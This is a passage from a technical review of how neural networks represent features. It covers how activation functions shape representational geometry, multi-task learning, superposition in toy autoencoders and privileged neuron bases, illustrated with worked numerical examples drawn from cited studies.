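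In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, the features were 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, each with 80 word pairs. Each pair gave one difference vector, and a direction's score was the average cosine similarity between its difference vectors. Linearizing the last block raised this score for all 18 directions, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average. It also raised the average accuracy of linear probes from 0.944 to 0.953. Each probe was trained on 40 of a direction's word pairs to tell the two languages apart and tested on the words in the other 40. Accuracy fell only for French to Spanish, from 0.850 to 0.838.

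Parallelism increases consistently, but accuracy improves by an average of less than one word out of the 80 tested in each direction, and the French–Spanish drop is exactly one word. The parallelism scores are also far below 0.5, so adding one word pair's difference vector to another word would usually move it farther from its target. Averaging the difference vectors of many pairs works better. If they were all equally long, each would have a cosine similarity of about 0.48 with the average of the other 79. The experiment also doesn't measure the law directly, because the law compares one layer before and after its activation function, whereas the running vector here also contains everything that earlier blocks added.

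### Tanh follows the labels, ReLU keeps more of the inputs

The activation function also changes what the weights learn. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer on four clusters of input points with random centres. The network had to output 0 for two clusters and 1 for the other two. The inputs have about as much interaction as signal (νx near 1) and the labels have no interaction, so the linear theory would predict a final parallelism of 1.

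They measured parallelism, CCGP and how well a linear classifier could decode the trained and untrained splits of the clusters. They also measured the alignment of the hidden vectors with the labels and with the inputs. To do this, they computed the dot product between the hidden vectors for every pair of inputs, then correlated these values with the corresponding dot products between the labels or the raw inputs.

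Both kinds of network learned the task, and a linear classifier could decode the trained split from either. In the Tanh networks, parallelism, CCGP and alignment with the labels were high, and the untrained splits became harder to decode during training. In the ReLU networks, the untrained splits became easier to decode, and the hidden layer's geometry stayed closer to that of the inputs.

Alleman and colleagues trace the difference to the rule that updates a neuron's incoming weights w. Each input x pulls w towards itself or pushes it away, depending on the input's label, with a force proportional to the slope of the activation function at w · x. Suppose a neuron should respond to two clusters with the same label, and w · x is 2 for the first and -0.5 for the second. ReLU has a slope of 1 at 2 and 0 at -0.5, so only the first cluster pulls on w, and the neuron specializes further in the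 cluster it already responds to. Tanh has a slope of 0.07 at 2 and 0.79 at -0.5, so the second cluster pulls about 11 times as hard as the first, and the neuron's responses to the two clusters become more similar.

Two modified versions of ReLU test this explanation. If Tanh's flattening on both sides matters, a ReLU capped at 1 should act like Tanh, and networks that used one behaved almost identically to Tanh networks. Shifting the ReLU so that it was linear around zero, without adding a cap, had only a modest effect. However, the cap also changes how the function directly affects parallelism. For large inputs, the capped ReLU is nearly a step from 0 to 1. Such a step is a constant plus an odd function, so it adds little interaction when the inputs are centred. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the function itself rather than from different weights.

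Alleman and colleagues then varied how easily a linear boundary could separate the two labels in the inputs. At one extreme, clusters with the same label were at opposite corners of a square, so no linear boundary could separate the labels, and parallelism stayed low for every activation function. Above a small threshold of separability, Tanh networks retained little of the input geometry, whereas ReLU networks changed gradually as separability increased. Strong noise during training made the Tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks.

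The contrast between Tanh and ReLU persisted with 8 or 32 clusters and with different numbers of labels. Parallelism fell when the labels had many dimensions, as the linear law predicts for labels that give every kind of picture its own output. Convolutional networks trained on photographs, including an 18-layer ResNet, showed the same contrast, though its size varied.

Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way, using a nonlinear theory. In their equations, erf networks end up close to the linear law, but ReLU networks depend less on the targets and more on the inputs. When the targets have no interaction, a linear network's parallelism always ends at 1. A ReLU network's parallelism, measured before the ReLU, ends at 1 only if νx is at most 1. For larger νx, it drops and approaches -1 as the inputs' interaction comes to dominate. This calculation assumes centred data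 and equally strong loop and colour signals.

### Training on many tasks at once

The growth equation also implies that training a network on one label does not strengthen other features. If the only target is whether a picture contains a loop, qy is zero for colour, and colour's part of the hidden layer stays as it was at the start. Latent arithmetic with colour would then depend only on the random initial weights.

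In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) studied how this changes when a network learns several tasks. They described each input by five continuous variables and used a separate network to scramble these into a sparse code of about 190 effective dimensions. A multilayer perceptron then learned yes-or-no tasks from this code. The correct answer for each task was determined by which side of a random boundary the input lay on in the original five-dimensional space, so it usually depended on several variables.

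They scored the last hidden layer by training a linear classifier on inputs from one half of the original space and testing it on the other half. A stricter test used the same split with a linear regression, which has to predict a variable's value rather than just a category. After training on one task, the layer had collapsed onto a line. With two tasks it was mostly a plane, and with at least as many tasks as variables, all five variables generalized to the other half. Networks trained by reinforcement learning, which receive rewards instead of correct answers, gave similar results.

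Counting unknowns suggests why the number of tasks must reach the number of variables. Suppose one task depends on x1 + x2 and another on x1 - x2. If the hidden layer carries both quantities, half their sum is x1 and half their difference is x2, so linear readouts can recover both variables even though neither task depends on one alone. A single task would give only one equation in two unknowns, which isn't enough to determine either variable.

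A yes-or-no label doesn't show how far an input is from the boundary, though, and the equations can't be solved without that distance. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling representations through multi-task learning*, show that noise can provide information about it. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, an observation 0.2 beyond a boundary gives an 84 per cent chance that the true point is on that side, and an observation 0.4 beyond it gives 98 per cent. A network that outputs the correct probabilities must therefore carry information about distance. They prove that such a network encodes the best estimate of the underlying variables, provided that there is some noise, there are at least as many tasks as variables, and the boundaries cover all directions in the space. If the output function is S-shaped, a linear readout can approximately recover this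 estimate.

Their experiments used recurrent networks, which process a series of noisy observations and update their activations after each one. With two variables, they trained linear readouts on three quadrants of the space and tested them on the fourth. The readouts explained 96 per cent of the variance in the fourth quadrant, compared with 97 per cent when training covered all four. More noise during training improved generalization, even though it made the training tasks harder.

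The readouts for the two variables approached right angles only when there were many more tasks than variables. In GPT-2 transformers, they were already close to right angles when there were as many tasks as variables. The angle between the directions along which the network writes the variables can differ from the angle between their readouts.

*A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) addresses feedforward networks. According to Yang and colleagues, it proves that difference vectors in the last layer are perfectly parallel when the training loss is at its lowest possible value, for any number of features. The linear law gives the same result for two features when the labels contain no interaction. The two results differ in scope, because the proof does not cover how training approaches the lowest loss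 or how parallel the vectors are when training stops early.

### Assumptions that ordinary training breaks

Ordinary training updates the readout and the hidden layer together. Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters in a network with four hidden neurons. They compared 12 runs in which the readout was always optimal with 12 in which it learned at the same rate as the other weights. The two sets of runs differed early in training, and parallelism had an early peak when the readout was always optimal. Later, the results became similar. The assumption that the readout is always optimal is therefore least reliable during the early overshoot, when the theory predicts the highest parallelism.

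The symmetry assumption fails whenever features are correlated. If most red pictures contain loops, the four kinds are no longer equally common, and the loop, colour and interaction parts no longer grow independently. Even the two-neuron network breaks the symmetry, because its a and d are not orthogonal after the ReLU. The formula based on their lengths gives a parallelism of 0.53, but the actual value is 0.6. The multi-task results may depend less on balanced data, because Vafidis and colleagues found that their networks still generalized when the input variables were correlated.

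Many training procedures also use weight decay, which continually shrinks all the weights. In the linear theory, W has no such penalty and the signal can grow forever. Weight decay on W would add a term -cq to the growth equation, where c is the strength of the decay. A part would then survive only if 2γ qx qy is larger than c. In the first example, the signal's qx qy is 100 times the interaction's, so for a wide range of c the signal would survive and the interaction would die out. Parallelism would then reach 1 and the arithmetic on the four means would become exact, even though both the inputs and the targets contain an interaction.

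## Toy networks that store more features than they have dimensions

The theory so far covers two features in layers with enough dimensions for both. A large network may represent far more features than a layer has neurons, in which case their directions can't all be orthogonal. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues shows what happens to sums in such a layer. Its hidden layer adds features exactly by design, so the remaining question is whether the features can still be recovered from the sum.

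### Reading the matrix WᵀW

Each input x lists the strengths of n features. A feature has strength 0 with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random strength between 0 and 1, independent of the other features. With m hidden dimensions, fewer than n, the network computes

h = Wx, x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction x', weighted by each feature's importance.

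The hidden layer has no ReLU. If w1, w2, ... are the columns of W, then h = x1 w1 + x2 w2 + ..., so feature i contributes xi wi whatever other features are active. All interaction vectors are therefore zero, and parallelism is 1 for every feature with a non-zero column, even before training. Adding wi to h has the same effect as raising xi by 1.

Before the ReLU, output i is

(wi · wi) xi + the sum of (wi · wj) xj over all other features j + bi.

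The matrix WᵀW contains all of these dot products. Its ith diagonal entry is the squared length of wi, which measures how strongly feature i reaches its own output. This entry is about 1 if the network stores the feature fully and 0 if it drops the feature. The off-diagonal entry in row i and column j is the interference that each unit of feature j adds to the reading of feature i. For the overlapping red and loop directions used earlier, (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), both diagonal entries are 1 and both off-diagonal entries are 0.6.

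Rotating all the columns of W together changes W but not WᵀW, so every output stays the same. Individual neurons in this hidden layer therefore have no particular meaning, unlike those in related toy models with a ReLU on the hidden layer.

The network learns the simplest solution when every feature is active in every input. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 20 features and five hidden dimensions, in which each feature was 30 per cent less important than the one before. WᵀW had ones on the diagonal for the five most important features and zeros everywhere else. The network recovers any sum of those five features without error. The other fifteen columns of W are zero, so adding one of them to h changes nothing, and the network always outputs that feature's average strength.

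### Two features on one line

Without the final ReLU, the network is linear, and storing more features than it has dimensions never lowers its loss. For equally important features, the loss is roughly the sum of (1 - wi · wi)² over all features, plus the sum of (wi · wj)² over all ordered pairs of different features. The first sum is the loss from not storing features fully, and the second is the loss from interference between them.

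If a network has five features to store in a plane, storing two at right angles and dropping the other three gives a loss of 3. Storing all five as vectors of length 1 gives a loss of at least 7.5 from interference, by a classical bound that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews. Shrinking all five vectors to a squared length of 0.4 reduces the total loss to 3, which is no better than dropping three features.

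A ReLU makes negative interference harmless as long as only one feature is active, because it turns the inactive feature's negative output into zero, the correct value. In the smallest example from Shi and colleagues, two on-off features share one dimension, with w1 = 1 and w2 = -1. The hidden value h is 1 when only the first feature is active, -1 when only the second is active, and 0 when neither is. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(-h) recovers the second. Both outputs are correct unless the two features are active together, in which case h = 0 and both outputs are 0.

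If each feature is active in 5 per cent of inputs, both are active together in one input in 400, and the ReLU readings explain 95 per cent of each feature's variance. The best linear reading explains only 50 per cent, however rare the features are. A linear probe can still detect the features, because it ends in a threshold, which does the same job as the ReLU here. The value of h separates inputs with the first feature from those without it at an AUC of 0.98.

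Latent arithmetic on this line is much less reliable than the probe. Adding w1 to an empty input switches on the first feature, as intended, but adding it to an input that contains the second feature erases both. Subtracting w1 from an input that doesn't contain the first feature switches on the second.

Elhage and colleagues mapped the conditions under which training produces this arrangement. They fixed the importance of one feature at 1, varied that of the extra feature from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often each was active, from always to 1 per cent of the time. The trained network ignored the extra feature, represented only that feature, or represented the two in opposite directions, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes.

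One can estimate a boundary by hand. When both features are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two strengths, and the square of that error averages 1/6. Let p be the probability that a feature is active and I the importance of the extra one. Storing both then costs (1 + I)p²/6 with zero biases. Dropping the extra feature costs I times its variance, p/3 - p²/4. The two costs are equal at

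p = 4I / (2 + 5I).

An extra feature as important as the first is therefore worth storing if each is active in fewer than 57 per cent of inputs. If the extra feature is a tenth as important, the limit falls to 16 per cent.

### A pentagon in the plane

Levine's five evenly spaced directions also appear in trained networks. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two hidden dimensions on five equally important features, each active in 5 per cent of inputs. In the solutions with the lowest loss, the feature vectors formed a regular pentagon.

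Number five unit vectors from 1 to 5 around the circle. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.309. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of -0.809. The first row of WᵀW is therefore

(1, 0.309, -0.809, -0.809, 0.309).

If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, these are the five outputs before the bias and the ReLU. A bias of -0.309 cancels the two small positive entries, the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the network outputs 0.691 for feature 1 and zero for the other four.

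| Hidden vector | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w1 + w2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w1 + w3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all five added | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| -w2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When neighbouring features 1 and 2 are active together, the network recovers both exactly, because the 0.309 that each adds to the other's reading cancels the bias. When features 1 and 3 are active together, both are missing from the output, and feature 2 appears there even though it wasn't in the input.

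A better reader could not fix this, because w1 + w3 equals 0.618 w2. Feature 2 alone at strength 0.618 therefore produces exactly the same hidden vector as features 1 and 3 together at strength 1. A corrected reader worked for red and the loop because two vectors in a plane can form a basis. Five vectors in a plane are too many to form one, so different combinations of features can have the same sum. Shi and colleagues give a smaller example in which three vectors 120 degrees apart add up to zero, so an input with all three features at equal strength produces the same hidden vector as an empty input.

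Subtraction has a similar problem. Since -w2 equals 0.618 (w4 + w5), subtracting feature 2 from an input that lacks it has the same effect on the output layer as adding features 4 and 5.

Such collisions matter little during training. At a frequency of 5 per cent, only one non-empty input in ten has more than one active feature, and half of the possible pairs are neighbours. But a researcher who adds a feature to an input that already contains others creates one of these rare inputs, where the network's errors add little to its average training loss.

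The trained pentagons differ slightly from the ideal one. Elhage and colleagues report that the vectors in the trained pentagons are longer than 1, which makes up for the negative bias. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of -0.447, the network outputs exactly 1 for a single feature at full strength, but outputs 0 for any strength below 0.31.

The pentagon also depends on how common each feature is. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature rarer, the other vectors moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution was two pairs of opposite vectors, with the rare feature dropped. So whether the network can read the sum of two features may depend on how common a third is. It may also depend on the training run, since training often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements.

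### Dimensions per feature

To measure how much room a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

Di = |wi|² / Σj (ŵi · wj)²,

where ŵi is wi scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. In the pentagon this is

1 / (1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 1 / 2.5 = 2/5.

The five values add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane. A feature with a dimension to itself has a value of 1, and each member of an opposite pair has a value of 1/2. A simpler average for the whole layer, m divided by the sum of all squared lengths, also gives 2/5 for the unit pentagon. Unlike Di, this average changes when all the vectors get longer by the same factor.

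In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. The values for individual features clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. Larger arrangements tended to split into smaller shapes like these, at right angles to one another. For example, seven features in three dimensions can split into five that form a pentagon and two that point in opposite directions, perpendicular to the pentagon.

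This split limits how much interference disrupts latent arithmetic. Features interfere only with others in the same shape, so adding one doesn't change the readings of features in perpendicular shapes. However, Elhage and colleagues suspect that such tidy structures are partly specific to their toy model.

In the network with five dimensions and 20 features of unequal importance, the less important features were the first to share dimensions as sparsity increased, initially in opposite pairs. The most important features kept their own dimensions for longer, but all 20 shared dimensions when the data was very sparse.

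### Partial and full representation

Polygons describe layers with thousands of features poorly. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) trained the same model on 10,000 equally important features with strengths between 0 and 2. In narrow layers, the features split into one group with vectors of ordinary length and another with vectors close to zero, even though all were equally frequent. As the layer widened, the first group grew steadily until it contained every feature. The paper calls these two regimes partial and full representation. Even in the partial regime, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

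The transition results from a balance of two costs. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width. Storing it causes interference, which grows with the number of features active at once and shrinks as the layer gets wider. If E is the average number of active features, the costs balance at a critical width of the order of

E log(n/E).

With 50 of 10,000 features active, this expression is about 265, and Guo and colleagues classify their networks as fully representing at widths of 350 and above. Widening the layer hardly reduces the loss below the critical width, but well above it, the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/m. When some features are more frequent than others, the rare ones get vectors last and the critical width rises.

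Latent arithmetic fails differently in the two regimes. Under partial representation, the vector of a dropped feature is almost zero, so adding it has almost no effect. Under full representation, every feature has a usable vector, but each reading contains interference from all the active features. Guo and colleagues approximate this interference as Gaussian noise. Relative to an average feature strength of 1, their formula gives a standard deviation of 0.43 at a width of 350 and 0.24 at a width of 1,000. Adding one more feature to a sum of 50 raises the noise by about 1 per cent, so a sum in such a layer should become unreadable gradually, without the sudden collisions seen in the pentagon.

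These are averages over typical inputs. Reading every possible combination of active features is harder, and Shi and colleagues show how much the required width depends on the readout method. A single linear map that can read any k active features needs a width that grows almost as the square of k. Methods that search for a sparse set of features consistent with h can work with a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

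### When interference helps

The features so far were independent, but real features often occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to put correlated features at right angles. When a network stored two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, each set got its own nearly orthogonal directions. If there is no room for right angles, correlated features end up side by side, and at higher densities they merge into a single vector. Features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions.

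The network therefore recovers common combinations of features best, and the sums that cancel are for combinations that never appeared in its training data. This is a problem for latent arithmetic, which is most interesting when it produces a combination missing from the data.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* replaces the artificial inputs with text. Each input marks which of 10,000 frequent words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The network is the same as before, but interference between words can now improve a reading.

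Suppose two words always occur together and share one dimension, with both columns equal to 0.707. All four entries of WᵀW are then 0.5. When both words are present, each output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is correct, but half of it is interference from the other word. The squared lengths of the columns add up to 1, whereas storing each word separately would need two dimensions and a total of 2. Weight decay therefore favours the shared dimension.

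Adding only the first word's vector to an empty input gives 0.5 for both words. The vector sum is still exact, but the readout recovers the first word's full strength only when the word that usually accompanies it is also present.

Trained networks also behave this way with real words. In held-out text, the network explains more than half of the variance of "Beatles", but it explains almost none when "Beatles" is the only word in the input. Interference from other words improves the reading in 81 per cent of the held-out samples that contain "Beatles". "Christmas" on its own gives a reading of only 0.2, and related words such as "December" supply the rest. When the related words occur without "Christmas", a negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false reading.

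Difference vectors partly solve this problem. Because h is a weighted sum of columns, the average h with "Beatles" minus the average h without it contains the column for "Beatles" plus a share of the column for every word that is more common alongside it. Adding this difference can make "Beatles" readable when adding its own column does not. But it also adds the band members' surnames, so a researcher who checks only whether "Beatles" is readable would wrongly conclude that the vector contains a single feature.

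Correlations also shape the overall layout. With 200 hidden dimensions, the word vectors form clusters by topic, such as sports or proper names. The clusters weaken at 800 dimensions and return when training includes weight decay. Even words that the network reconstructs badly fall into sensible clusters. A feature's vector can therefore have the right neighbours, and perhaps pass a nearest-neighbour analogy test, even when the network reconstructs that feature badly.

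The months form a circle in calendar order because each month occurs more often with its neighbours than with distant months. A separately trained linear decoder still recovers the month features, explaining 98 per cent of their variance. Each month has its own direction, and the circle is the arrangement of these twelve directions, so a circle of feature vectors doesn't by itself contradict the claim that each feature is one-dimensional.

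The arrangement also depends on the number of dimensions. In a synthetic version with 12 cyclically correlated features, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposite pairs when it had six to ten. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own orthogonal direction. The signal for a given month could therefore be strengthened by a neighbouring month in one network, weakened by the opposite month in another, and unaffected by other months in a third.

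### Features that carry a value

All the features in the toy model are presence-coding, meaning that a longer vector along a feature's direction represents more of that feature. The cosine directions described earlier are what *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* calls value-coding. The position along a value-coding direction represents a number, such as an angle or a coordinate, that a linear readout can recover.

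In one experiment, a network learned a vector for each of the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States and had to classify the position of one city relative to another, such as north-west. Linear probes trained on some of the city vectors explained 98 per cent of the variance in the coordinates of held-out cities. Keeping only the two coordinate directions reduced the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing them reduced it to 22 per cent. Networks that learn modular addition rely on cosine and sine directions in a similar way.

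The network arranges the city vectors like a map because subtracting coordinates solves the task. Unlike the earlier examples, this arrangement does not come from correlation, since each pair of cities occurs only once in the data and no two cities appear together more often than any others.

Value-coding features don't fit the additive definition well. Scaling a feature's vector doesn't represent more of the feature, as the cosine example showed, and adding two vectors doesn't represent both features together. For example, the average of the vectors for Seattle and Denver has the coordinates of a place in Idaho, so reading the coordinates recovers neither city. A city's vector may also have a separate part that marks the city's presence, in which case only the coordinate part would violate the definition.

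Differences still make sense. Seattle minus Denver is a displacement of about 8 degrees north and 17 degrees west, and adding it to a third city's vector should give the point displaced by that amount from the third city. The four points form a parallelogram and the analogy works, although the arithmetic moves a location rather than adding or removing a feature.

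## Neuron axes and other candidate feature directions

To add or remove a feature, a researcher first has to choose a direction. The neuron axes are the obvious candidates because they come with the network. They would be useless in the toy networks of the previous section, because rotating all the feature vectors together left every output unchanged. Whether neuron axes deserve special attention depends on what the network does next with the layer's vectors.

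### Rotating a layer and rotating it back

Suppose one layer computes h = Wx and the next computes Vh, with no activation function in between. Let R be a rotation matrix and R⁻¹ its inverse, which rotates everything back. Replace W with RW and V with VR⁻¹. Every activation vector rotates, but

(VR⁻¹)(RW)x = VWx,

so the network computes the same function as before. No test of inputs and outputs can tell the two versions apart, even though a feature that lies on one neuron in the first may be spread over every neuron in the second. Elhage and colleagues point out that any invertible matrix would work in place of R. Rotations are the special case that also preserves lengths and angles, and with them every cosine similarity.

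A ReLU between the two layers removes this freedom. In the two-neuron network, the red picture with a loop gives (0.2, 3.6) before the ReLU, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. If we first rotate by 90 degrees, which turns (y1, y2) into (-y2, y1), the vector becomes (-3.6, 0.2). The ReLU cuts it to (0, 0.2), and rotating back gives (0.2, 0). The second neuron's 3.6 is lost, so the dot product with f1 gives 0.12 for red instead of 3.

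Only a few changes of axes survive a ReLU. Suppose a new neuron receives ay1 + by2. For the next layer to undo the change with a matrix, the new neuron's output must be a weighted sum of the old ones:

ReLU(ay1 + by2) = p ReLU(y1) + q ReLU(y2) for all y1 and y2.

Setting (y1, y2) to (-1, 0) and then to (0, -1) shows that neither a nor b can be negative. Setting (y1, y2) to (1, 0) gives p = a, and (1, -1) then gives ReLU(a - b) = a, which is false if a and b are both positive. Each new neuron must therefore be a positive multiple of a single old one, so ReLU permits only reordering and positive rescaling. Tanh permits reordering and sign flips but not rescaling. *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) uses the same 90-degree rotation as its example of a change that ReLU does not permit, and notes that ReLU and Tanh are both compatible with reordering.

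A basis is privileged when something in the architecture treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. Features may then align with those axes, but they don't have to. This different treatment comes from the usual practice of applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, as *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) explains. A nonlinear function can instead act on the whole vector, for example by applying Tanh to its length and keeping its direction. Rotating the vector before or after applying this function gives the same result, so the function favours no axes.

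### Toy networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer

Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model, so that h = ReLU(Wx), and left the rest of the model unchanged. They used ten features and five neurons, and made each feature 25 per cent less important than the one before. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

When features were active in at least half of the inputs, each neuron carried one feature. At frequencies between about 20 and 50 per cent, the three most important features each had their own neuron, and the next three shared the remaining two. Ignoring length, the columns of W for those three features were (1, 1), (1, -1) and (-1, 1) on the two shared neurons. As features became rarer, fewer neurons carried only one feature. At 4 per cent and below, each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible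 pairs of the five neurons.

Latent arithmetic can give wrong results with the code for three features on two neurons. Suppose the columns are exactly (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). After the ReLU, the three features on their own produce (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding the activation vectors of the second and third features gives (1, 1), which is the activation vector of the first. But an input that contains both the second and third features gives (0, 0), because their contributions cancel before the ReLU.

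The network does not need the hidden ReLU for this task. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden neurons biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons above zero, where a ReLU is linear. They therefore switched to a task that requires the ReLU, computing the absolute value of each feature. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), the simple solution uses two neurons per feature, and networks with three features and six neurons learned it.

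In a layer with 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron responded to a single feature as long as features were active in at least 30 per cent of inputs. At 10 per cent, a few neurons responded to more than one. At 1 per cent, the layer contained both single-feature and heavily mixed neurons, and at 0.1 per cent every neuron was heavily mixed. Many of the mixed neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would wrongly conclude that it responds to only one feature.

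Some neurons were shared unequally between features. In one pattern, a neuron has an incoming weight of 2 for feature A and -1/2 for feature B, and outgoing weights of 1/2 and 2. Both features come out at the right strength, but each unit of A adds 4 to the reading of B, while each unit of B adds only 1/4 to the reading of A. A second neuron suppresses B's output whenever A would raise it. The side effects of editing such a layer would depend on which feature one adds.

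### Three layers with different causes for mixed neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Shi and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to show why such neurons do not imply superposition, although researchers often take them as a sign of it.

| | On the neuron axes | Rotated by 45 degrees | Five directions in a plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) and (-0.71, 0.71) | a regular pentagon |
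| Features that affect neuron 1 | one | both | all five |
| Dot products between features | 0 | 0 | 0.31 or -0.81 |
| How to recover the features | read each neuron | take a dot product with each direction | a nonlinear readout, if few are active |

The rotated layer and the pentagon both have polysemantic neurons, but only the pentagon has interference. The original red and loop directions, (0.6, 0.8) and (-0.8, 0.6), also produce polysemantic neurons without interference, because they are orthogonal. These neurons are hard to interpret only because of the choice of coordinates.

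Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions. A set of features is in superposition if each has a non-zero dot product with at least one other and a single decoder can recover them all to a stated accuracy. By this definition, the red and loop directions, which have a dot product of 0.6, are in superposition even though two features fit into two dimensions. Shi and colleagues separately measure how many features a decoder recovers per dimension. Only a ratio above 1 means that the layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

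Applying the definition requires knowing the feature directions, which are not given for a trained network. The definition also describes a layer before any activation function. If a ReLU follows the rotated layer, it changes the representation of the second feature alone from (-0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71). The rotation is then no longer harmless, because the ReLU removes the negative component.

Features far from the neuron axes can still make use of a nonlinearity, however. Consider 100 neurons with GELU and a feature of strength x. If the feature lies on a single neuron, the output is GELU(x), which is 0.84 at x = 1 and -0.16 at x = -1. If it is spread evenly, its direction has 100 entries of 0.1 and each neuron receives only 0.1x. Reading the outputs along the same direction gives

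100 × 0.1 × GELU(0.1x) = 10 GELU(0.1x),

which is 0.54 at x = 1 and -0.46 at x = -1. The layer roughly halves the feature whatever its sign, which a linear layer could do just as well. Making the feature ten times stronger, by the square root of the number of neurons, restores the bend. The outputs at x = 10 and x = -10 are 8.4 and -1.6, exactly ten times the single-neuron values. The drawback is that a stronger feature also interferes more with the others. ReLU doesn't need the extra strength, because 10 ReLU(0.1x) is the same as ReLU(x).

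The signs of the entries matter more. If half of the 100 entries are -0.1, the reading along the feature's own direction is exactly x/2 at every strength, for both GELU and ReLU. With ReLU, the nonlinear part is |x|/2 along the direction whose entries are all 0.1. Switching on such a feature changes the layer's output in a direction that has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the original. A difference vector measured after the activation function can therefore differ from the direction set by the incoming weights, even when only one feature is active.

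### Do activation functions pull activations onto the axes?

If neuron axes are special because the activation function is applied along them, applying it along other axes should move the effect. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this with small autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it) trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR). Bird applied Tanh along a different set of directions, for example 48 directions in a layer of 24 neurons. To see where the activation vectors lay, Bird swept a cone, extending about 26 degrees on either side of its centre line, through the planes containing pairs of these directions and counted the vectors inside it.

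After training, but not before, activation vectors clustered along the activation function's directions or midway between them. In one digit autoencoder, the same sweep along the neuron axes or random directions showed almost no pattern. This evidence suggests that activations cluster along neuron axes only because designers usually apply activation functions along those axes.

A follow-up by the same author, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025), compared ordinary Tanh with the version that acts on the length of the whole vector and so has no special axes. In autoencoders with 18 latent neurons, ordinary Tanh led to narrow beams of activation vectors along the neuron axes or diagonally between them, while the other version led to a mostly smooth cloud. Leaky ReLU and its rotation-compatible counterpart differed in a similar way. The measured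 layer came before any activation function, so the function could not have squeezed the vectors directly. Training must have adjusted the incoming weights to suit the function that followed. Deeper networks without special axes also formed some clusters, mostly away from the neuron axes, which suggests that the images themselves account for part of the clustering.

Only the activation function changed in these experiments, so they isolate its effect unusually well. They measure where images fall in the latent space, judged largely from plots, which is not the same as the direction of a feature. A beam midway between two axes consists of images that activate both neurons equally. In the earlier study, Bird also interpreted a few hand-picked directions, including one that seemed to separate pictures of sky and water from woodland scenes, but called these results preliminary. The evidence that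 neuron-by-neuron functions shape a layer is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they give each feature its own neuron.

*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves the stronger claim under stricter conditions. The layer must have exactly as many neurons as there are underlying variables, no neuron may output a negative number, and training must pick the solution with the smallest average squared activity among those with the lowest loss. Each neuron then represents exactly one variable, up to reordering and positive rescaling. The condition on negative outputs is essential because rotating a vector doesn't change its squared length, so minimizing squared activity alone can't favor the neuron axes over a rotated set of directions.

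How the ban on negative outputs favours the axes depends on which combinations of features occur, as *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) explains. Let two features s1 and s2 each be 1 or -1, with all four combinations equally common. Storing each feature on its own axis requires two neurons with outputs s1 + 1 and s2 + 1, where the offsets keep the outputs from going negative. Their squared outputs add up to 4 on average. Rotating the features by 45 degrees gives (s1 + s2)/√2 and (s1 - s2)/√2. Each of these can fall to -1.41, so each needs an offset of 1.41 instead of 1, and the average total rises to 6.

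Now suppose that only one feature is non-zero at a time, so that the pairs are (1, 0), (-1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, -1). The total is 3 when the features lie on the neuron axes. The rotated neurons never fall below -0.71, so they need smaller offsets, and the total is 2. A layer that keeps activity low would put the features on the neuron axes in the first case and off them in the second, although the features are uncorrelated in both.

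### Four ways to look for directions

When features don't align with individual neurons, a researcher has to estimate their directions from activations or weights. Principal component analysis, linear probes, sparse dictionaries and eigenvectors of the weights all produce directions, but they optimize different things. They disagree even in the second version of the two-neuron example, where red has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the loop has (1, 0). This comparison assumes that the two features vary independently and by the same amount, and that no activation function changes the values.

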